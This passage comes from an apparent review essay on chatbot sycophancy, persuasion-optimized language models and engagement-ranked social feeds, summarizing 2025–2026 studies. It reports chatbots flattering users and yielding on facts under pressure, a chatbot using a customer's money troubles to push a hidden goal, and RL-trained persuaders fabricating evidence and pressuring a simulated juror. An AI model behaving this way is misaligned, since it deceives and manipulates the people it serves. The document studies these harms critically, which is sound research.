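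GG also suggests that the public reacts to flattery only above some level, because HH was sycophantic enough to be funny and GG apparently was not.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined sycophancy about people's conduct instead of their factual beliefs. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did.

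That wording could mean an increase of 49 percent or of 49 percentage points. Human advisers in the study endorsed the user 39 percent of the time, so the models' rate would be about 58 percent on the first reading and about 88 percent on the second. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, reports counts for every model. On general requests for advice, the rates ran from 77 percent for a small Mistral model to 94 percent for DeepSeek and averaged about 87 percent. The gap is therefore in percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

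These rates, however, cover only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. This excluded 57 to 86 percent of the models' answers, depending on the model, and 68 percent of the human ones. As a share of all answers, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and humans did so 12 percent of the time. That gap is still large, but two of the smaller models no longer exceed the human rate.

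The results from the other two sets of prompts also need careful interpretation. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. For example, GPT-4o praised the intentions of a person who had hung bags of trash on a tree because the park had no bins. The last set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Models endorsed these acts in 47 percent of their explicit answers, but there were no human answers for comparison.

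### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect readers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read one AI-written reply, which told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. In the other experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

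| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendly tone nor the label changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Knowing that the advice came from a machine, as a warning label would tell them, therefore did not protect them.

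Participants also rated the sycophantic version's answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live chat were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. A similar pattern appears in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges that might disempower them in ways they would regret. These users may have missed a problem, or they may have really wanted to hand over a decision.

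The experiments lacked a comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The differences in the table could therefore be partly due to the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. People may also have preferred the sycophantic version only because they disliked a chatbot that was bound to condemn them.

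People's intentions right after one chat also may not match what they later do. Someone who feels vindicated may still apologize a few days later, after talking to a friend. The researchers came closest to measuring behavior when they had people write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical advice, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic advice. Writing such a letter is harder than ticking a box, but easier than sending one to a real family member.

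### Flattery is easier to notice than agreement

Stanford's research summary, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, states that participants reported the sycophantic and critical AIs to be objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart. The evidence in the 2025 preprint is weaker than the summary implies. The researchers had GPT-4o search participants' written impressions for any mention of objectivity or fairness. It found such mentions in 7 percent of impressions of the sycophantic AI and 8 percent of impressions of the critical one. More than nine in ten people didn't raise the subject, and each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two.

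*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 students who were new to machine learning as they tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots behaved alike when the student was right. When the student had a mistaken idea about the fault, one chatbot endorsed it and the other politely corrected it. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and held on to more of their misconceptions. Yet 71 percent said they had noticed no difference between the two, and on average the students rated them equally helpful and reliable. The group was small, but this is close to a direct test of whether users can tell when a chatbot is designed to please them.

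People do much better when somebody asks them to look for sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for this purpose, had people rate chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The average ratings were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average for the sycophantic chatbots was higher than about 99 percent of the ratings given to the others. People noticed uncritical agreement as well as fawning. But they could learn from the questionnaire what to look for, and the chatbots were designed to be far apart.

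These results may differ because people had different cues. Both chatbots in *Invisible Saboteurs* had a friendly tone, so the students could have spotted the agreeable one only by knowing that their own idea was wrong. People could recognize HH by its gushing language, which they could notice without knowing the subject. A user who watches for flattery will notice gushing, but may miss a chatbot that calmly confirms a mistake.

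An experiment with a more recent model supports the same conclusion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to be extremely agreeable, and one given no special instructions. They first measured how often each version's final answer to a factual question was right after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right 82 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 60 percent, and the extremely agreeable version 9 percent.

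Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the four versions. They rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 on a five-point scale, and in the accuracy-first version at 3.73. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying, although it had been instructed to stay respectful. Their ratings of trust, respect and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the extremely agreeable one.

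The topics were matters of opinion, so nobody saw a chatbot abandon a correct fact, and the results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a cooler tone. But the ratings wouldn't have helped a developer find out which version gave way on facts. Users rated the version most likely to hold firm lowest, and their ratings didn't distinguish the version that almost always gave way from the standard product.

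### Does sycophantic advice lead to worse decisions?

The best evidence on the other side comes from an economics experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with somebody else. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot, before making a final choice. Unlike the experiments on personal conflicts, this one compares sycophantic advice with no advice.

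The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when simply echoing their views would have moved them further apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite effect on people's choices. In tasks with a correct answer, people also became slightly more accurate.

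The likely reason is that even a biased adviser mentions things the user hadn't considered. Sycophancy was still a drawback, because the extra-sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one did. But even it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. These results suggest we shouldn't assume that an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. They may not apply to a quarrel with a sister, where the user has more pride at stake and is the only source of facts.

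Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng's participants rated a sycophantic chatbot more highly, but they were comparing it with one that condemned them, so the two results need not conflict. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, they suggest that approval peaks somewhere near the level of sycophancy that chatbots already have, which Conlon and Schwardmann also think may be the case.

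This pattern should reassure anyone who worries that competition will make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. But the pattern also means that users' approval gives companies little reason to reduce sycophancy below its present level. We would expect approval to peak at about the current level if companies had tuned their chatbots to users' liking, but the pattern doesn't prove that they did.

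### Sycophancy in the models of late 2026

Most researchers test models through the APIs that companies provide for software developers, while the public mostly uses apps and websites. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same Reddit disputes through both. They counted answers that validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's framing of events. They also counted cases where a model cleared both parties when each told their side of the same dispute.

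| Model | Sycophantic in the public app | Sycophantic through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four chatbots are more sycophantic in their public apps than in the versions researchers usually measure. Companies may add instructions to their apps that make the chatbot warmer, but Klem and Peters could not establish the cause. They also acknowledge that their measure may overcount sycophancy, since softened criticism is sometimes just polite. Telling both parties to the same dispute that they are not at fault is harder to excuse. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in its app than through developer access, while DeepSeek did it far less often in its app (43 percent, compared with 82 percent through developer access).

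Klem and Peters also describe an earlier audit of overt praise, the kind of sycophancy that made HH notorious. ChatGPT's average intensity score, on a scale up to 3, fell by about half, from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Yet in Klem and Peters's own test of subtler sycophancy, a later ChatGPT model had the highest overall rate. The two measures are too different to show that one kind replaced the other. Still, the results roughly match what the argument about selection predicts, which is that complaints remove the flattery people notice but not subtler agreement.

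To avoid counting kindness as sycophancy, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, scored chatbots separately on whether they gave in to the user and whether they acknowledged the user's feelings. Another AI model played the user and pressed each chatbot over five messages. In one example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, with no evidence of intent. A chatbot can sympathize with the team lead's frustration and still pass, but it fails if it agrees to call the delay deliberate.

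Of the eight models the researchers tested, Grok 4.6 gave in least often, in 26 percent of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. The rate was 27 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 42 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 55 percent for GLM 5.3 and 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't measure how often the models give in during everyday use, because the researchers made the conversations difficult and favored ones that a DeepSeek model had already failed. The timing of the failures matters more for users. Of the failures the AI judge cited, 94 percent came after the chatbot's first reply, so a person who tries out a chatbot with a single question usually won't see it give in.

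Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a remedy open to many users, telling the chatbot to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27 to 3 percent, and Gemini's from 64 to 7 percent. But the chatbots also became colder. Gemini ignored or misdescribed the user's feelings in 42 percent of the relevant conversations, up from 5.5 percent. An instruction that asked for warmth as well as accuracy cut Gemini's sycophancy to 25 percent without making it colder, but the researchers had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, which few users could do. Someone who simply asks for accuracy will probably get it, but in a colder manner, like that of the chatbot Naveed and Fain's participants trusted least.

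## What happens when persuasion itself is the training target

A developer can train a system to persuade using only a record of how far people's beliefs moved, without asking anyone to judge its answers. Political campaigns and advertisers have obvious reasons to train systems this way. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that developers also train models to negotiate and run businesses, which both involve persuasion.

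### Giving reasons and exploiting weaknesses

Changing someone's mind isn't wrong in itself, since teachers and doctors do it every day. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the case holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

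In an example from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks the company's chatbot whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no instruction to favor either, the chatbot recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. After the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. This went beyond ordinary salesmanship because the chatbot used the customer's own difficulty to pressure them instead of arguing for the voucher on its merits.

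Of the 15 models the researchers tested, 14 pushed a hidden goal of this kind, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. The goal came from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that training teaches models to exploit people.

A defender of persuasive systems can say that persuading people with facts respects their judgment, so a system that does this well need not exploit anyone. Critics reply that if the training signal measures only whether people changed their minds, it is the same whether they were persuaded by good reasons or bad ones. Both could be right, because a system trained this way could persuade with facts, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will.

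### An experiment with 707 political positions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. Each model was instructed to persuade the person of one of 707 political positions. In all, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

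The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same kind of selection as keeping the highest-scoring of 100 answers, except that the score predicts persuasion instead of approval. The researchers also trained some open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

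The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change added to the shift in opinion and how much the models' share of accurate factual claims rose or fell.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | Higher among models given the same later training |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 | Not reported |
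| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Reward model for persuasion (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model increased the open models' persuasive effect by about a third, from 7.3 points. The preprint (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. Their candidate replies may have been too similar to give the reward model much to choose from.

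Telling the model about a person's views and background made it only slightly more persuasive, and helped far less than telling it to use facts. This is surprising because many people fear that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak spot. At first glance, the result seems to support the neutral tool argument.

### More claims and more false claims

To measure accuracy, the researchers had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims. Its scores correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84), and it rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate.

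The best predictor of persuasion was the number of claims a chatbot made. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a shift of about 0.30 points. But the instructions and training that produced more claims also tended to make the claims less accurate.

False claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the versions they tested, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They therefore think inaccuracy is more likely a byproduct of persuasion than its cause.

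Training a model to persuade can make false claims more common even if they are only a byproduct. Suppose each claim shifts opinion by 0.30 points whether or not it is true. Four true claims then shift it by 1.2 points, and adding two false ones raises the shift to 1.8. A reward model that has learned this pattern will score the version with the false claims higher, even though two more true claims would have worked just as well.

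The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Opinion shifted by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent. A person therefore heard roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of 5 and 1. Both defenders and critics of the neutral tool argument can cite this result, because accurate claims rose about threefold and inaccurate ones about sevenfold.

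### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments covered public policy, investing and health supplements. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second group talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

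The study separates a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behavior). The researchers measured propensity only in the conversations about public policy. There, 30.3 percent of replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers told the model to use them, and 8.8 percent when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs, their willingness to sign a petition or their donations.

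The results elsewhere were less consistent. The version told to manipulate did better on one measure of belief change in investing and on one in health. People were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's environment. These are correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

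So propensity and efficacy were not reliably correlated. This supports the defender, because a system can persuade people without relying heavily on manipulation. It also supports the critic, because a developer who measured only changes in belief would have scored the two versions about the same in public policy, although one used manipulative cues more than three times as often.

These experiments used instructions rather than training on persuasion. The findings also may not carry over to other places, because participants in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison.

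### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. They told the models to use the fact-heavy approach that had worked best in the earlier study, but didn't train them to persuade. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

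This supports the earlier finding that AI persuades by making many claims. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews with 34 people, who were shown manipulative and neutral answers side by side. The interviewees readily spotted blatant tactics, such as a chatbot pretending to be an authority, but often took flattery and wordiness for ordinary chatbot behavior.

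In the closest thing to a field test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with a professional canvasser. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. But the participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, unlike most people a campaign approaches. The effects of the political conversations also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

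In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion about conspiracy theories, where the facts are clearly on one side. They conclude that people are not inherently harder to sway with misleading AI than with informative AI. However, telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Debunking also produced more large changes of belief than promotion did, and later corrections could reverse the effects of promotion.

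### Training a model on belief change alone

Choosing among a dozen replies is a fairly mild form of optimization. Wei's team went further and used reinforcement learning to train the persuading models themselves, rewarding them almost entirely for belief change, with a small extra reward for formatting.

The researchers used real criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether each claim had any basis in it. In an 1804 murder case, for instance, the record described a local rumor about a ghost. A prosecutor claimed that no one had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the crime, and the researchers' AI auditor identified this claim as a fabrication.

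When the juror began with a 10 percent belief in guilt, training raised the average shift toward conviction from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for the other. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also pressed the juror more, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief." They also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

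Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger changes of belief, but misrepresentation, false information and pressure had some of the strongest associations. The reward measured only the change of belief, so it gave the models no incentive to prefer honest methods. A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence could add to it only by inventing evidence, which may also help explain why fabrication grew so much.

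The models may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. During training, they became worse at recognizing their own fabrications when the researchers asked about them, so some of the manipulation was unintentional. When the researchers taught the models to recognize fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used misleading or coercive tactics nearly as often. Penalizing those tactics during training cut them by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter.

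This is the most direct test of the critics' claim about the training signal, but the juror was a language model, and a person might have been more suspicious. The same model also audited the arguments, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the count of fabrications.

### How far do the accuracy results support the critics?

The evidence strongly supports the claim that the signal is the same whether people are persuaded by good or bad reasons. In the experiments with people, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners rarely knew which they had heard. A developer who looked only at changes of belief could not tell either.

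The evidence that training on people's beliefs favors falsehood is weaker. In the cleanest test, the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used on open models reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.22 percentage points. Much larger drops followed an instruction to use facts and an update to GPT-4o whose training OpenAI has not fully described. The large rise in fabrication occurred in Wei's simulation. Stronger training on real people's beliefs might have a similar effect, but none of these studies has tested it.

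Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of whether a system respects someone's judgment. A chatbot that gives ten true arguments for a policy and omits the best objection would get a perfect accuracy score, though its listener might lack what they need to decide well. A false claim can also be an honest mistake. So the accuracy results can't establish how often persuasive systems exploit people, and they probably miss some forms of exploitation.

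The defender is right that a persuasive system can rely on facts. But keeping its claims true requires something besides the persuasion signal, such as an instruction to be accurate or a penalty for fabrication. Both made the models less persuasive in at least some cases, so a campaign that cares only about winning has a reason to leave them out.

The neutral tool argument still applies to that campaign, which chose the goal and is responsible for pursuing it. The argument is a much weaker reason to hold the persuaded person responsible, because they didn't choose the goal, often couldn't tell which claims were false, and may have felt well informed afterward.

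## Do recommender systems serve people's preferences or work around them?

Unlike a campaign that trains a chatbot to persuade, a company that runs a feed usually hasn't chosen an opinion it wants people to hold. It wants people to keep using the product, so it ranks posts by how each person is likely to respond to them. Defenders say this gives people what they want. Critics say feeds favor what people click on over what they endorse, change what people want, and harm users. Critics often make these claims together, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

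### How an engagement ranker scores a post

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, along with the formula it used to rank posts. Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published its formula before. For each post, the system predicts the chance that a particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying to it. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

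score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Machine learning models use people's past behavior to estimate how likely a user is to take each action, such as liking or replying to a tweet, but people at Twitter choose how much weight each action gets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists four of the 2023 weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click on a profile.

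Suppose the system has two posts for a user named Ana. One is a friend's photo of a garden, and the other is a stranger's insult aimed at the party she votes for. With invented chances for these four actions, the scores are:

| Action | Weight | Garden photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% → 0.020 | 1% → 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% → 0.135 | 4% → 0.540 |
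| Profile click | 12 | 0.5% → 0.060 | 1% → 0.120 |
| Total | | 0.315 | 0.690 |

Ana is five times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult scores more than twice as high because replies carry a large weight and insults provoke replies.

A large weight on replies doesn't prove that a company values quarrels. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that one viewer will take that action, and doesn't count what other people have already done. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* equates one reply that the post's author engages with to 150 likes, because the weights are 75 and 0.5, but this ratio is easy to misread as a comparison of actual replies and likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of newer code, adds that rare actions need larger weights to affect the ranking at all.

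### What X uses now

In August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published much more code than before, including its current weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes the same basic method, in which a model based on Grok, the company's language model, predicts engagement and combines the predictions into a weighted score. The model now makes about 60 predictions for each post, including how many seconds the person will spend looking at it.

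In the August code, a like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5 and a profile click to zero. Copying a post's link, presumably to send it to somebody, had a weight of 20. With these weights, Ana's garden photo scores 0.17 and the insult 0.23. X also multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which lowers the insult to about 0.17, level with the photo. A predicted click on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, so if Ana had even a 0.2 percent chance of clicking it on the insult, the photo would score clearly higher.

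X keeps changing these numbers. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that, in a later release, the number for a like had risen to 0.708 and the number for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies so that predicted replies to them would no longer count, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was active. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is exactly what X runs.

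X's algorithm has also changed how it treats viewing time. In 2023, Narayanan was glad that Twitter apparently didn't predict how long a person would pause on a post, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gave a small weight to each predicted second of viewing. In October, Elon Musk said X was working to better predict viewing time and which posts people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long post may well be a better sign of interest than liking it, but people also read to the end of things that infuriate them.

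### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried to choose a better signal than passive viewing. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions," mainly conversations among friends and family. He cited research linking such contact to well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company also had a business motive, because its staff worried that users were posting and commenting less.

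In 2021, The Wall Street Journal described what followed, using internal documents from the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. Under the new scoring, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Facebook used comments as a proxy for meaningful conversation, but angry arguments also produce long comments, and the scoring didn't distinguish them from friendly exchanges such as congratulations on a new baby.

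Publishers and political parties soon noticed which posts did well. Parties in several European countries told Facebook that the change had pushed them toward attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. Facebook's own researchers warned of unhealthy effects on news and politics.

Facebook later reduced some of the weights. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company had eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were as active as before. This suggests that at least some of the anger had not benefited the business.

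Internal memos and politicians' complaints show an effect that the example of Ana leaves out. Ana's ranker sorts posts that already exist, but people who write posts watch what succeeds and write more of it, so changing the weights can change which posts get written as well as the order they appear in. The memos and complaints can't establish how much of the hostility the new weights caused.

### What people click and what they say they want

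Economists call the preferences they infer from behavior revealed preferences, and the ones people report stated preferences. Engagement ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences. A decent argument for this is that people flatter themselves in surveys. Someone may claim to want foreign news because it sounds better than celebrity gossip, and then enjoy the gossip. But the same person may spend 20 minutes reading a quarrel between strangers and wish they hadn't.

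In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users posts that the algorithm had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed, and asked about each one. Among the political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest posts. For hostility toward the other political side, the figures were 46 percent and 38 percent, respectively. Users said the hostile posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

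Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, which supports the algorithm's defenders, but they did not prefer its political choices. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but this ranking may have introduced its own bias by favoring views the users already held.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in two of their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. A mismatch is not always bad for users, though, since they would miss a lot if their feed showed only posts that matched their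 values.

People choose different feeds when they have another way to express what they want. In the two experiments reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 and 250 participants set how much weight their feeds should give to different values. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. These results don't show whether participants would keep using such feeds after the novelty wore off.

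The evidence that feeds favor posts users click on over posts they endorse is fairly strong for political posts on Twitter and X, because users' answers about individual posts agree with their answers about their values. It is weaker for other content, such as cooking videos and holiday photos. Most of the evidence comes from one platform.

### Can a feed change what people want?

A ranker that favors what users click on over what they endorse misrepresents their preferences. It might also change those preferences until they match the clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) study how recommendations change people's preferences.

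Suppose a man clicks on 30 percent of the gardening posts he sees and 20 percent of the angry political ones, but after seeing ten angry posts he becomes absorbed in the subject and clicks on 40 percent of them. A system that maximizes the chance of a click on the next post will always show him gardening, and will get about 30 clicks from 100 posts. A system that maximizes total clicks across all 100 will show him angry political posts instead and get about 38 clicks, 2 from the first ten posts and 36 from the other 90.

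Some shifts of this kind are unobjectionable. A listener who tries jazz because a music service suggested it may be grateful. A developer who wants to prevent bad shifts therefore needs a baseline for acceptable ones. Carroll's team considers two kinds of baseline, the preferences people started with and those they would have developed under other recommendations, such as random ones. The team then penalizes a recommender for moving people too far from these baselines.

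In one of their simulations, a recommender trained without the penalty scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had by then, −0.08 by their original preferences, and −1.09 by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. A recommender trained with the penalty scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. A company that measured only current engagement would have chosen the recommender trained without the penalty.

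The researchers simulated these users and decided how their preferences could change. There is less evidence from real people. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) found that people's own ratings moved toward the rating the system displayed, even when that rating was arbitrary. This effect is on how people report their taste just after seeing a rating, and it may not last.

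The nearest thing to a test on a working feed is an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. This switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others, while the rest kept the feed they already had.

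Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to about the 55th percentile. These users were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

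The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. Of those who got the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts afterward, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also found 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had been given the algorithm. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so its earlier recommendations continue to affect what they see.

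This is decent evidence that a feed can change what people choose to see, but not that X's system changed those choices *in order to* win more engagement. X's owner may have political preferences that affect the ranking, and the researchers could not separate these from the pursuit of clicks. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else, and the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

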